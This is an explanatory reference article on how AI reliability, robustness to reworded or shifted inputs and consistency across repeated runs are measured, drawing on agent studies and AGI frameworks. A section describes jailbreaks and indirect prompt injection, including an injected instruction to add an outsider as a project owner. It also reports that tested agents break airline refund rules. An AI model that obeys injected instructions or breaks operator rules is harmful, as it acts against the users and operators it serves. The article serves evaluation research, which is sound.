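# Reliability under distribution shift and adversarial prompting: how it is measured and whether it is separate from general AI capability

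## What do reliability, distribution shift and adversarial prompting mean?

In AI testing, reliability is how well a system's performance holds up when its tasks are repeated or changed, or when someone attacks it. An ordinary benchmark score leaves out most of this, because it only measures the share of a fixed set of tasks that the system solved, with particular wording and on one occasion. People who use the system phrase their requests differently, and a few try to trick it.

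One example comes from ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent (a model that carries out a task in several steps using tools) moves through a simulated house, opens drawers and puts objects where it is instructed to. In *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability*, Kim, Song and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that had become very good at this game through reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. It succeeded 95.8% of the time on instructions in the game's own wording, such as "put a book in sidetable". The researchers then reworded the instructions without changing the house or the goal. The agent still succeeded 89.2% of the time when the rewording kept the names of the objects, but only 12.1% of the time when it replaced them with synonyms, as in "put a novel in the end table".

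Missing vocabulary does not explain a fall that large. Given the full list of object labels, models of this size matched nearly 80% of the synonyms to the right object, compared with about 1% for guessing. But during the task, agents that could see the target took it in more than 90% of cases when the instruction used its original name, and in only 20% to 56% of cases when it used a synonym. Changing the noun was enough to stop them acting on knowledge they had. These are small models, and the largest in the study, with 24 billion parameters, lost about a fifth of its original success rate across all the paraphrases.

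*Clean accuracy* is the share of tasks a system solves under a benchmark's original conditions, here 95.8%. *Breadth* is the range of different tasks it can do under ordinary test conditions. An agent that can also fix code and book flights has more breadth, regardless of whether it understands "end table". *Robustness* is the part of reliability that concerns changed or attacked conditions, and the agent's robustness was weak when instructions used synonyms. *Consistency* is the part that concerns repeated runs of the same task under the same conditions. An agent is inconsistent if it moves the book on one run but wanders off on the next, given the same instruction in the same house.

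*Relative loss* is the drop in accuracy from clean to changed conditions, divided by clean accuracy. In the ALFWorld study, the agent scored 95.8% under clean conditions and averaged 61.8% across all kinds of paraphrase, so its relative loss was (95.8 − 61.8) / 95.8, or 35.5%.

### Average success and worst-case success

In this section, x is a task and s(x) is the probability, over many runs, that the agent succeeds at it. A test has N tasks, and a tester prepares k altered versions of each, where xᵢⱼ is version j of task i. Three quantities cover most of what researchers measure.

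Clean accuracy is average success on the original tasks:

C = (1/N) Σᵢ s(xᵢ)

Shifted accuracy is average success on the altered ones:

S = (1/N) Σᵢ (1/k) Σⱼ s(xᵢⱼ)

Worst-case accuracy counts, for each task, only the version on which the agent does worst:

W = (1/N) Σᵢ minⱼ s(xᵢⱼ)

(If the shifted tasks are wholly new ones, S is just the agent's average success on the new set.)

Shifted accuracy and worst-case accuracy can differ widely, as an invented example shows. An agent solves 90 of 100 requests as written. Someone then writes ten paraphrases of each request, and the agent solves 810 of the 1,000. Its shifted accuracy is 81%, a relative loss of 10% from the original 90%. Worst-case accuracy counts a request as solved only if the agent solves all ten paraphrases. If the 190 failures fall on 60 different requests, only 40 requests pass, so worst-case accuracy is 40% and the relative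 loss is 56%.

The two calculations use the same agent and the same thousand paraphrases, and differ only in whether somebody chose among the paraphrases. An attacker searches for an input that makes the agent fail, and that input may look perfectly ordinary. The search can be short. If three of a request's ten phrasings fail, someone who tries them in random order will need 2.75 attempts on average to find one that does. The *attack success rate*, the share of attacks that succeed, therefore means little without the number of attempts. Against this agent, it would be 19% for an attacker with one blind try per request and 60% for an attacker with ten.

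Average accuracy also doesn't determine worst-case accuracy. Worst-case accuracy would be 81% if the same 190 failures fell on just 19 requests, each failing in all ten phrasings, but zero if every one of the 100 requests had at least one failure.

 

Worst-case accuracy is also easy to mismeasure, because s(x) is a probability and testers often see only one run. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every phrasing of every request, with failures occurring at random, has a true worst-case accuracy of 90%. But if testers run each of ten paraphrases once and count a request as failed when any run fails, only about 35% of requests pass (0.9^10). The gap comes entirely from inconsistency between runs, but it looks like sensitivity to wording. Running each paraphrase several times would distinguish the two.

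*On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (Cao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) made the comparison on varied user requests, each with ten paraphrases that people had checked by hand. Its scores are win rates against a GPT-4 model's answers, not the share of tasks solved. Llama-2-70B-chat, an open model, scored 32.2 on the original wordings, 29.2 on average across all eleven wordings, and 9.4 on the worst wording of each request. Some of the drop to 9.4 may be due to chance of the kind just described. ChatGPT's average was higher than its original score, at 20.0 across the eleven wordings compared with 17.5 on the originals.

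The bad wordings also varied from model to model. Three sizes of Llama-2 shared only 2% of their worst prompts, so finding a damaging paraphrase mostly requires testing candidates on the model in question. *Same Question, Different Words* (2025) describes finding the worst paraphrase that keeps a prompt's meaning as a hard problem. A measured worst case therefore usually overestimates how well the model would do on its true worst prompt, since a better search might find a paraphrase that lowers performance further.

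The meaning of a failure depends on which alterations the tester permits. If a paraphrase changes the task, failing it doesn't show that the agent is unreliable. Kim and colleagues had three annotators compare 328 of their paraphrases with the originals and, after reviewing the split votes, judged that 97.3% kept the meaning. The same problem arises when testers vary the user's behaviour. In *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints*, Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026) audited 872 conversations from an earlier test that used simulated users with different temperaments. They found that the simulated user had made an error that mattered to the task in 28% of the conversations.

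Their own method searches over descriptions of how a customer behaves. It rewrites a description, runs the agent against it and favours versions that produce more failures, while screening out those in which the simulated customer abandons the goal or gets the facts wrong. GPT-5.4 solved 81.5% of telecom support tasks with the standard simulated customer and 56.2% with the customer found by the search. Success rates fell in all 28 pairings of seven agents with four kinds of task. This attacker is weaker than the one in the formula for W because it must use a single persona for the whole set of tasks. If the ten paraphrases in the invented example were ten styles of speech, and the attacker had to use the same style for every task, the agent's success rate would be somewhere between 40% and 81%.

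### Covariate, label and concept shift

Paraphrasing is one source of *distribution shift*, a difference between the inputs a system was trained or tested on and those it now receives. Statisticians sort shifts by what has changed. Let p(x) be how often each input occurs, p(y) how often each correct answer occurs, and p(y | x) how the correct answer depends on the input.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the distribution of labels given an input, p(y | x), stays the same. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then tested on cartoons of them. A paraphrase that preserves meaning is also covariate shift by construction, since it changes the wording without changing the right action.

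In label shift, the frequency of each answer, p(y), changes, while the distribution of inputs for each answer, p(x | y), stays the same. For example, a disease may become more common while its symptoms stay the same. Suppose a diagnostic model correctly classifies 95% of healthy people and 70% of sick people. Its accuracy is 92.5% when one person in ten is sick but 82.5% when half are, even though the model has not changed.

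Concept shift is a change in p(y | x) itself. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) mentions a word that once signalled a bad opinion and becomes slang for something good, so that a review containing it now deserves the opposite label. (Other lists are longer. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) includes sub-population shift, where the same groups turn up in new proportions.)

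The type of shift affects how much of a drop in score is due to the model. Under covariate shift, the rule linking inputs to answers still holds, so a good enough model can keep its score. Under concept shift, that rule changes, so a model that behaves exactly as before starts giving wrong answers. This change may be impossible to detect from the inputs alone. In the textbook's extreme example, the pictures stay the same, but every cat is now labeled "dog" and every dog "cat".

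### What counts as unfamiliar to a model that has read the internet

All of this assumes that the training distribution can be described. That is possible for a classifier trained on a labelled set of photographs, but far harder for a language model trained on much of the internet. *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (2024) notes that the training corpora are too large to define precisely what a model has not seen, and *LUNA* (2023) notes that outsiders often can't access them. Researchers therefore use proxies for unfamiliarity.

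One way to test a model under distribution shift is to use material that appeared after its training data ended. *LUNA* notes that such tests soon go out of date as new models arrive. Recent text may also still resemble the text the model was trained on. A report of last week's football match, for example, reads much like one from ten years ago.

Another is rarity. Kim and colleagues deliberately kept archaic synonyms such as "love apple" for tomato and "cackleberry" for egg, which are valid but which few people now write. Rare words can still appear in training data, however. Words like these were also among the few paraphrases that failed the meaning check, so it is least certain that the test is fair for the inputs most likely to be unfamiliar.

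Testers can also alter the format. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports doing this with a model trained from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of stories that GPT-4 wrote and that should contain no typos. The experimenters added typos to a chosen percentage of the words, so they could control the size of the shift and had good reason to believe the typos were new to the model. But this is a toy setting, and a model trained on web forums has already seen many typos. If a large commercial model's score holds up on any of these proxy tests, the model may be robust, or it may have been trained on similar material.

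### Jailbreaks and indirect prompt injection

*Adversarial prompting* means writing or altering input to make a model misbehave. In a *jailbreak*, the user does this to get a response that the model's developers want it to refuse. In an *indirect prompt injection*, someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email or a web page, to divert it from the user's task. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), distinguishes the two by what the attacker controls. The attacker in a jailbreak is the system's primary user and works through ordinary queries, while the attacker in an indirect injection controls an outside resource that the system takes in. The user is often the victim of an indirect injection and may never see the hidden instructions.

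*Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes injections from jailbreaks by authority. An injected instruction comes from a source with no right to command the agent, while a jailbreak comes from a user who has that right but asks for something outside the permitted limits. The wording alone cannot settle whether an instruction is an injection. One of the researchers went through all 45 injection tasks in two benchmarks, AgentDojo and WASP, and found for each a plausible setting in which a legitimate user would ask for the same thing. For example, an instruction to add an outsider to a software project as its owner is an attack if it comes from a stranger's web page, but routine if a user gives it because the team has a new technical lead. Some of the 45 settings are more far-fetched than others, but the argument needs only that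 harmless-looking text can be an attack and alarming text can be a normal request. Checking the source of an instruction does not stop a jailbreak, because the instruction does come from the legitimate user.

Jailbreaks and injections also differ in what counts as success in s(x). A model succeeds against a jailbreak by withholding what the user wants, while an agent succeeds against an injection by finishing the user's original task and ignoring the planted one. An agent can also pass an injection test because it lacks the skill to carry out the injected task, and Siu and colleagues cite results from WASP in which agents looked safe for this reason. Such an agent has already accepted the attacker's instruction, so greater skill alone would make it more dangerous.

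Researchers define these terms differently. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a Princeton study by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), reliability covers how well an agent handles natural variation and accidental faults and how well it predicts its own failures, but not how it handles attacks. Security evaluators focus almost entirely on attacks. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), uses robustness to mean how well a model resists attempts to hijack it. Calling a model "robust" may therefore mean that it performed well on average across harmless rewordings, or that it withstood hundreds of determined attackers.

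## Why measure reliability apart from breadth of ability?

Researchers who call reliability "a distinct axis" of AI progress may mean any of three things. The first is that reliability and breadth are defined differently. The second is that they vary independently, so knowing how many tasks a model can do reveals little about how consistently it does them. The third is that they improve through different work, so developers who only add new abilities shouldn't expect reliability to improve too.

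Different definitions do not settle the other two claims. Shoe size and reading ability are defined separately, but in a primary school they rise together because older children have bigger feet and have read more. They still respond to different things, since reading lessons improve reading without changing shoe size. Conversely, two scores might be unrelated across today's models because each developer started from a different place, yet both might rise whenever a developer trains a model for longer.

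Reliability is easy to define separately from capability. Rabanser and colleagues designed their reliability metrics so that a gain in accuracy would not automatically produce a gain in reliability, and they describe the dimensions they measure as "independent of raw capability". But this independence comes from how they wrote the formulas, and others can define more dimensions in the same way. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review, uses their four dimensions (consistency, robustness, predictability and safety) and adds recoverability and governability for systems that keep memory or act on the outside world. All six are sensible to measure, but it takes data to show that a model's score on one isn't already determined by its scores on the others.

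*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) applies a standard check from psychology to AI testing. A good measure should correlate with measures of related things (convergent evidence) and not with measures of unrelated things (discriminant evidence). If reliability is a single quality separate from breadth, models that give steady results on repeated runs should also tend to give steady results when testers reword the task, and a model's breadth should not predict either score. The Princeton group found that reliability rose much more slowly than accuracy across 15 models. This suggests that reliability is separate but doesn't establish it, because two scores can rise at different speeds and still rank the models in the same order.

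There is less evidence that improving reliability takes different work from broadening ability. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) interviewed experts about what keeps current systems from automating most cognitive labour. AISI's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* lists reliability separately from adaptability, original insight and the ability to do long tasks. It notes that models may invent facts because their training rewards confident claims, rather than because they lack the ability to do better. If so, changing the reward would reduce this problem, and adding abilities would not. Rabanser and colleagues found that confidence estimates improved noticeably in recent models while consistency barely changed. They suspect that developers trained for better confidence estimates, but could not confirm this because the companies keep their training methods private.

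### Two agents with the same score

The basic argument for measuring reliability separately, which holds whatever these correlations are, is that two agents with the same accuracy can differ in how consistently they solve each task. Suppose two agents each average 60% clean accuracy on a 100-task test. Agent A solves the same 60 tasks every time, so in the notation used earlier, s(x) is 1 for those tasks and 0 for the other 40. Agent B has a 60% chance of solving each task on each run, so its s(x) is 0.6 for every task.

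A tester can't distinguish A from B with a single run, because one score doesn't show that B's score typically varies by about five tasks from run to run. Averaging many runs doesn't help, since both averages settle at 60%. The tester has to compare the runs task by task. Over five runs, A solves the same 60 tasks every time, while B solves only about eight tasks in all five (0.6^5 is 7.8%).

A company could give A the 60 tasks it solves and leave the other 40 to people, and A would not fail on its share. B will fail on 40% of any set of tasks the company picks, even the eight it has solved every time so far. Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline agent that, asked five times about the same refund under the same policy, approves it three times and denies it twice, so no rule about which customers to send to it would make it fair.

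Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) uses the same contrast to argue that reliability should be an evaluation objective in its own right. The draft, the US standards institute's proposed guidance for benchmark testing, discusses how many times to run each test item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton researchers reply that repeated runs also measure a property of the agent, and that testers should require them.

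The argument assumes that somebody can recognise the 60 tasks. Real requests are rarely identical to test items, so the company needs a rule that covers new ones. If A succeeds on all domestic bookings and fails on all international ones, the rule is obvious. If its successes follow no visible pattern, nobody will know in advance whether A will be consistently right or consistently wrong on the next request. The rule also has to hold when the wording changes. The household agent described earlier was nearly perfect at "put a book in sidetable" but did worse when "novel" replaced "book", so a rule that approved it for moving books would have been unreliable.

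Repeated runs show how consistent an agent is, but an independent check is needed to show whether its answers are correct. *Confident and Wrong* (2026), which ran each model five times on each task, describes coding agents that return the same confident, wrong patch every time. The paper warns about this result in particular because people usually take agreement between runs as a good sign.

B may even be the better agent when attempts are easy to check. If a programmer can run a test suite on every attempt and keep the first one that passes, B will solve 99% of tasks within five tries (1 − 0.4^5), while A will never get past 60%. This doesn't work for refunds, because an agent can't pay a customer and then try again. The value of consistency therefore depends on what happens to the output. Rabanser and colleagues similarly distinguish augmentation, where a person reviews an agent's work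 before it takes effect, from automation, where nobody does. They think that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. They add that an agent that produced the same ideas every time would be poor at brainstorming.

### Precedents in engineering and law

Industries in which failures kill people set numerical targets for reliability. US aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, as Rabanser and colleagues report. They classify possible failures as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and require lower probabilities for the worse ones. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so no manufacturer can prove that an aircraft meets the target through test flights alone. Even much looser targets would be hard to verify for AI. Showing with 95% confidence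 that an agent fails on fewer than one task in 1,000 requires about 3,000 independent tasks without a failure, and the two benchmarks in the Princeton study had 26 and 165 tasks.

This precedent supports a separate axis less than it first appears to. Classical engineering defines reliability as a success rate, the probability that a system does its job without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. A component can meet a target of one failure per billion hours whether its failures are random or always happen in the same circumstances. Reliability in this sense is therefore closer to accuracy, measured for a long time in realistic conditions, than to the steadiness that separates A from B.

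Rabanser and colleagues accept that the classical definition of reliability doesn't carry over to agents. The definition requires an agreed meaning of failure, but an agent may reach the right result by an unsafe route. It requires a known mix of demands, but an agent may encounter web pages and instructions that nobody listed in advance. It also requires fixed operating conditions, but an agent's software and users keep changing. The researchers offer their metrics as a working substitute until someone can specify these things. The engineering tradition still supports requiring more than a benchmark average before anyone deploys a system.

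Legislators have also listed these qualities separately. *Article 15* of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. The European Commission's summary of *Article 15* explains that providers must declare accuracy levels in the instructions for use, that systems should be resilient to errors and faults, and that cybersecurity covers adversarial examples (inputs altered by an attacker to cause a mistake). The Act thus uses "robustness" for resistance to accidental disturbance and "cybersecurity" for resistance to attack, while this reference calls both robustness. The Act does not yet specify how much of each quality is enough, and the Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks. Under the Act as amended in July 2026 by the European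 Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), these duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to the products covered by Annex I.

In the US, NIST similarly defines accuracy and reliability separately in AI 100-1, its voluntary framework for managing AI risk. Accuracy is how close results come to the true values, and reliability is whether a system can keep doing its job without failing for a set period under set conditions. The framework also states that accuracy and robustness "can be in tension with one another". If raising one can lower the other, they cannot be the same thing. The legal lists are weaker evidence that the two are distinct. Even if accuracy and robustness nearly always go together, a legislator has good reason to name both, since a provider might otherwise neglect one.

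### Where frameworks for general AI put reliability

Several research groups have tried to define and measure artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches people across most cognitive tasks. They agree that breadth of ability matters but disagree about what role reliability should play.

*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes "levels of AGI" that grade systems on performance (how well they do a task compared with people) and generality (the range of tasks on which they reach that standard). A "Competent AGI" must match at least the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. Reliability has no separate grade, and Morris and colleagues count it as part of performance when they discuss Gary Marcus's definition of AGI, which asks for reliability comparable to a human's. They use the same idea to dispute the claim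 that the language models of 2023 were already AGI, arguing that a model that can write code or do mathematics but is "not reliably correct" isn't yet performing well enough.

Their critics have mostly wanted more detail about breadth. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel found the labels "narrow" and "general" too crude and proposed five levels based on the number and diversity of tasks a system has mastered. Agents A and B would look equally general on any such scale that uses average success.

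*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives equal weight to ten abilities, including mathematics, working memory and speed, based on a leading theory of human cognition. GPT-5 scored 57% overall. Reliability is not one of the ten, though the paper covers parts of it. Avoiding invented facts counts for 4 of the 100 points, under long-term memory retrieval, and GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on it. The paper also treats rewording questions as a defence against cheating, because a model that has trained on the test should score lower when an evaluator rephrases it. A lower score would reduce confidence in the model's other results but would not be scored separately.

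Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) also name ten faculties in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a newer Google DeepMind framework, and compare a system with a sample of adults on each. They observe that the same system can give "wildly different results" when it repeats a task, and list this randomness as a source of uncertainty in a capability estimate, along with badly written prompts and contaminated data. This is the opposite of the Princeton view. A tester who treats the variation as noise will repeat the test until the average is precise. For agents A and B, that would give two very precise scores of 60%, and the report would not show the difference that matters to the company.

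Burnell and colleagues recognise that a system's safety and reliability depend on more than its ability. They point to its propensities, meaning what it tends to do rather than what it can do, but leave these outside their taxonomy for others to measure. They also want separate tests of any system in the setting where someone plans to use it. In their appendix, however, they describe sensitivity to small changes in text as a flaw in how models perceive text, so they treat at least one kind of brittleness as a weakness of ability.

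Two proposals build robustness into the scale. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) sets numerical conditions for each level on the way to AGI. A system at the bottom level may run scripted workflows with high autonomy but fails after minor changes. To reach the next level, it must, among other things, use at least three tools with at least 60% success under "mild shift". *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) scores a system on each family of tests by its lowest result in that family, and lets each level specify how much decline it tolerates when testers alter the tests. A system with broad abilities could remain at a low level on either scale because it was brittle. But a system's level doesn't show exactly how robust it is, because two systems on the same level could exceed the minimum by very different amounts.

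### Would enough capability make reliability redundant?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that a separate reliability score is useful when accuracy is below 100%, because models with equal accuracy can still fail in very different ways. They are answering the objection that developers should simply keep raising accuracy, which would eventually make a separate score unnecessary. They accept this reasoning at 100% accuracy, where a model is perfectly consistent and can also be perfectly calibrated (its stated confidence can match its success rate) by always claiming to be certain.

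As accuracy rises, agents with the same accuracy can differ less in consistency. Consistency here is the chance that two runs of the same task give the same verdict, averaged over the test. At 60% accuracy, it can be anywhere from 52%, as with agent B, to 100%, as with agent A. The minimum rises to 82% at 90% accuracy and 98% at 99% accuracy. High accuracy therefore forces outcomes to be consistent, so the objection is right about this part of reliability well before accuracy reaches 100%.

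Robustness has no such floor. An agent can succeed on every task as written and fail on every reworded version, because clean accuracy measures only performance under the original conditions. The objection works for robustness only if "accuracy" means success under every wording, fault and attack that the agent will meet. Accuracy in that sense already includes reliability, and an ordinary benchmark score doesn't measure it.

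*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examines what is left to measure when agents score near the maximum on a benchmark. It uses CORE-Bench, in which agents must reproduce published research from its code and data. One agent solved all 39 tasks in the researchers' corrected version, and several others solved 97.4%. The researchers then ran five agents five more times each and found that the more accurate agents were also more consistent. This is weak evidence because it comes from only five agents, and the squeeze just described would produce some of the correlation automatically.

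The five agents succeeded in 93% of runs but reported an average confidence of only 32.1%, and none of them did better than chance at telling its successes from its failures. An operator therefore could not have relied on these agents to identify which answers to double-check. Each agent had only about 14 failures on average, so the test might have missed a weak ability to spot them. Still, the agents underestimated their success rate by about 60 percentage points. If the objection were right, there would be little left to fix at this level of accuracy.

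In the blog post *New Paper*, Princeton researchers Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan give three reasons why they could be wrong to expect reliability to hold back deployment. One is that their choice of metrics is partly subjective, although they fixed the list before running the experiments. Another is that accuracy might get high enough that nobody minds how the remaining failures are distributed. For high-stakes autonomous work, they put that point at 99.9% to 99.999%, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on track to get there. An agent that handles 10,000 requests a day would fail 100 times a day at 99% accuracy, ten times a day at 99.9%, and once every ten days at 99.999%.

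Their remaining reason is that reliability could improve more slowly than accuracy and still improve quickly. A straight line through their results would reach perfect reliability in about three years. They don't trust that extrapolation, because they expect going from 90% to 99% to be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%. Getting from 90% to 99.999% would then take four equally hard steps, although a chart in percentage points would show almost all of the progress in the first step. They concede that it is too early to know which pattern progress will follow.

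### Is coping with novelty what intelligence is?

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) raises a deeper objection, that any measure of intelligence should centre on performance under changed conditions. Developers can make a system skilled at almost any task with enough training data or built-in knowledge, so a high score may only show how well they prepared it. Adding more tasks doesn't solve the problem, since developers can prepare for those too. A test of the system itself has to use situations that neither the system nor its developers anticipated. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much experience it needed.

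On this account, the household agent that could not put a "novel" in the "end table" has less of the ability than its first score of 95.8% suggested, rather than a separate reliability problem. Breadth as ordinary benchmarks measure it also becomes doubtful, because a system might solve many tasks by memorising what each one requires. Hendrycks and colleagues include Chollet's concern but give it much less weight. They treat solving novel problems as part of on-the-spot reasoning, one of their ten equally weighted components. That component also includes ARC-AGI, the series of puzzles that grew out of Chollet's paper.

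Chollet's argument is strong for large shifts, where a system must work out something new. It applies less to small ones, such as a typo or a synonym, which usually require no new skill. Chollet reserves the word "robustness" for handling new examples of a familiar kind of task, and ranks it below coping with a broad range of situations or with entirely new tasks. The argument also doesn't apply to agent B, which fails on a task it solved a minute ago, or to an agent that obeys an instruction hidden in an email, because neither has met a problem too novel for it to solve.

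Even where the argument applies, it supports reporting the scores separately. A tester who wants to know how much of a model's skill comes from preparation needs its results on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks, and averaging them would hide the difference Chollet wants to see.

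## How stable are results when a task is repeated or reworded?

Testers summarise repeated runs with two scores whose names differ by one character. *pass@k* is the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in k runs, and *pass^k* is the share that it solves in all k. As before, s(x) is the agent's chance of success on task x and N is the number of tasks:

pass@k = (1/N) Σᵢ [1 − (1 − s(xᵢ))^k]

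pass^k = (1/N) Σᵢ s(xᵢ)^k

The chance of succeeding at least once in k runs and the chance of succeeding in all k runs both equal clean accuracy when k is 1, and the gap between them widens as k grows. An agent with a 90% chance of success on every task will almost certainly solve any given task at least once in eight runs, but it will solve the task in all eight runs only 43% of the time (0.9^8). With a 99% chance of success per run, it will succeed in all eight 92% of the time.

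In *ReliabilityBench*, Gupta (2026) credits pass^k to τ-bench, a test in which agents deal with simulated customers. pass^k suits customer service because eight customers with the same valid request should all get the same correct result. pass@k suits work where somebody can check every attempt and keep a good one, like the programmer with a test suite in the previous section.

The 43% figure assumes that the agent has the same 90% chance of success on every task. If it instead always solves the same 90 tasks out of 100 and fails the other 10, its pass^8 is 90%.

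When an agent has been run only a few times, squaring its success rate overestimates, on average, its chance of succeeding twice in a row. If it solves a task in four runs out of five, squaring gives 0.8², or 64%. A better method is to count pairs of runs. Five runs contain ten pairs, and both runs succeeded in six of them, which gives 60%. The same counting works for longer streaks, but five runs are too few to estimate pass^8, the chance of eight successes in a row, without further assumptions.

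### How the Princeton study tested its agents

In the Princeton study, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models using both repeated runs and several kinds of changed conditions. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and were released between March 2024 and May 2026.

The researchers used two benchmarks, GAIA and the airline part of τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. A grader compares the agent's short final answer with a key. In the airline tasks, the agent talks to a simulated customer and can change bookings in a database. The agent passes only if the database ends up in the expected state. The researchers kept 26 of the 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors.

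The researchers ran each task five times. Where possible, they set the temperature (which controls how randomly the model picks its next word) to zero. Outputs can still vary at that setting because of rounding in the hardware and the way servers group requests. Developers often need a higher temperature to get the best accuracy, so the researchers warn that their results may overestimate how reliable agents are in ordinary use.

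For the rewording test, GPT-4o wrote five versions of each task in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. The only screening the researchers describe is removing stray formatting and dropping versions shorter than ten characters. That may be too little, because one of their own examples makes the task easier. The original question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. One paraphrase asks "whats the population of paris", so the agent no longer has to identify the country or its capital.

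The format test changed how the content was presented but not the content itself. A flight database might return "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00", or call a field "flightNumber" instead of "flight_number". In the fault test, software interfered with 20% of the agent's tool calls, simulating timeouts, server errors and refused connections. The researchers also asked each agent after every task how confident it was, and had GPT-4o check the transcripts for broken rules, such as refunding too much.

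### The formulas for consistency and robustness

Outcome consistency measures whether runs of the same task agree on success or failure. If p̂ₜ is the share of runs of task t that succeed, and there are T tasks, then

C_out = (1/T) Σₜ (2p̂ₜ − 1)²

A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the runs split three to two. The score is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. This equals 2a − 1, where a is the chance that two runs with success rate p agree, so the score is zero when runs agree only as often as coin flips would.

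Robustness is a ratio of accuracies, which the researchers calculate separately for faults, formats and paraphrases:

R = min(Acc_changed / Acc_original, 1)

This is one minus the relative loss, capped at 1, so an agent that falls from 60% to 54% scores 0.9. It measures average rather than worst-case performance.

Two more consistency measures compare runs by how often the agent takes each type of action and by the order of its actions. Another measures how much cost and time vary. *Predictability* is 1 minus the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the agent's stated confidence (from 0 to 1) and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). The researchers average consistency, robustness and predictability into an overall reliability score, but they report safety separately because an average could hide a rare disaster.

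### What the study found

The study's online dashboard, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, gives overall reliability scores between 0.69 and 0.87, averaged across the two benchmarks. Accuracy ranges much more widely, from 16.7% to 80.0%.

On GAIA, agents coped well with faults and new formats but differed widely on paraphrases. In Princeton's *Benchmark* table for GAIA, 14 of the 15 agents scored 0.95 or above for faults, and the other scored 0.62. Scores ranged from 0.91 to 1.00 for changed formats and from 0.66 to 1.00 for paraphrases. Outcome consistency ranged from 0.58 to 0.84.

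Seven agents serve as examples of the results on the 26 airline tasks. Princeton's *Provider* tables give the figures for Google's models, and its *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and the matching entries for GPT-5.2 and Claude 3 Haiku give the rest.

| Agent | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Faults | Changed formats | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.1% | 0.79 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
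| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.8% | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.8% | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.0% | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

An agent's scores also depend on the benchmark. In Princeton's *Agent* summary for GPT-5.5, consistency across all the measures is 0.84 on the airline tasks but 0.61 on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the airline tasks leave fewer ways to go wrong, because the agent has a short list of tools and most requests call for a particular sequence of them. On GAIA, reading a question slightly differently can lead the agent to run a completely different web search.

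Agents chose similar types of action from run to run, but varied the order. On GAIA, consistency scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.90 for the mix of actions and from 0.53 to 0.79 for their order. The researchers call this a "what but not when" pattern and see it as a weakness in planning. Some gap is to be expected, though, because two runs with the same mix of actions can still differ in order. Cost and time also varied a lot. Their GAIA scores imply that an agent's use of resources typically varied by 26% to 62% of its average.

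Newer models were better at estimating their overall success rate, but not reliably better at identifying which tasks they had failed. On the airline tasks, most models' confidence scores were no better than chance at separating successes from failures. The exceptions were Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7, whose scores were modestly better than chance.

Rule-breaking became much rarer. The GPT-4o judge flagged a violation in 64% of Claude 3 Haiku's airline attempts and in 6% of GPT-5.5's. Charging or refunding the wrong amount was the most common violation across all the models.

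### The fault test is milder than it looks

Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents handle technical failures well but have trouble when a task is reworded. The design of the fault test may explain part of this. According to the pseudocode in their appendix, the testing software selects 20% of tool calls for a fault, then retries each one up to three times before the agent sees an error. The retries succeed with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%, so all three fail only 10.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), and the agent sees an error on about 2% of its calls.

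An agent that makes ten calls per task would then encounter at least one error in 19% of tasks. Even if every error caused the task to fail, the agent would still score about 0.81. Scores near 1.00 suggest that agents recover from most errors, but the test can't show how well they would perform if a service failed on every fifth call.

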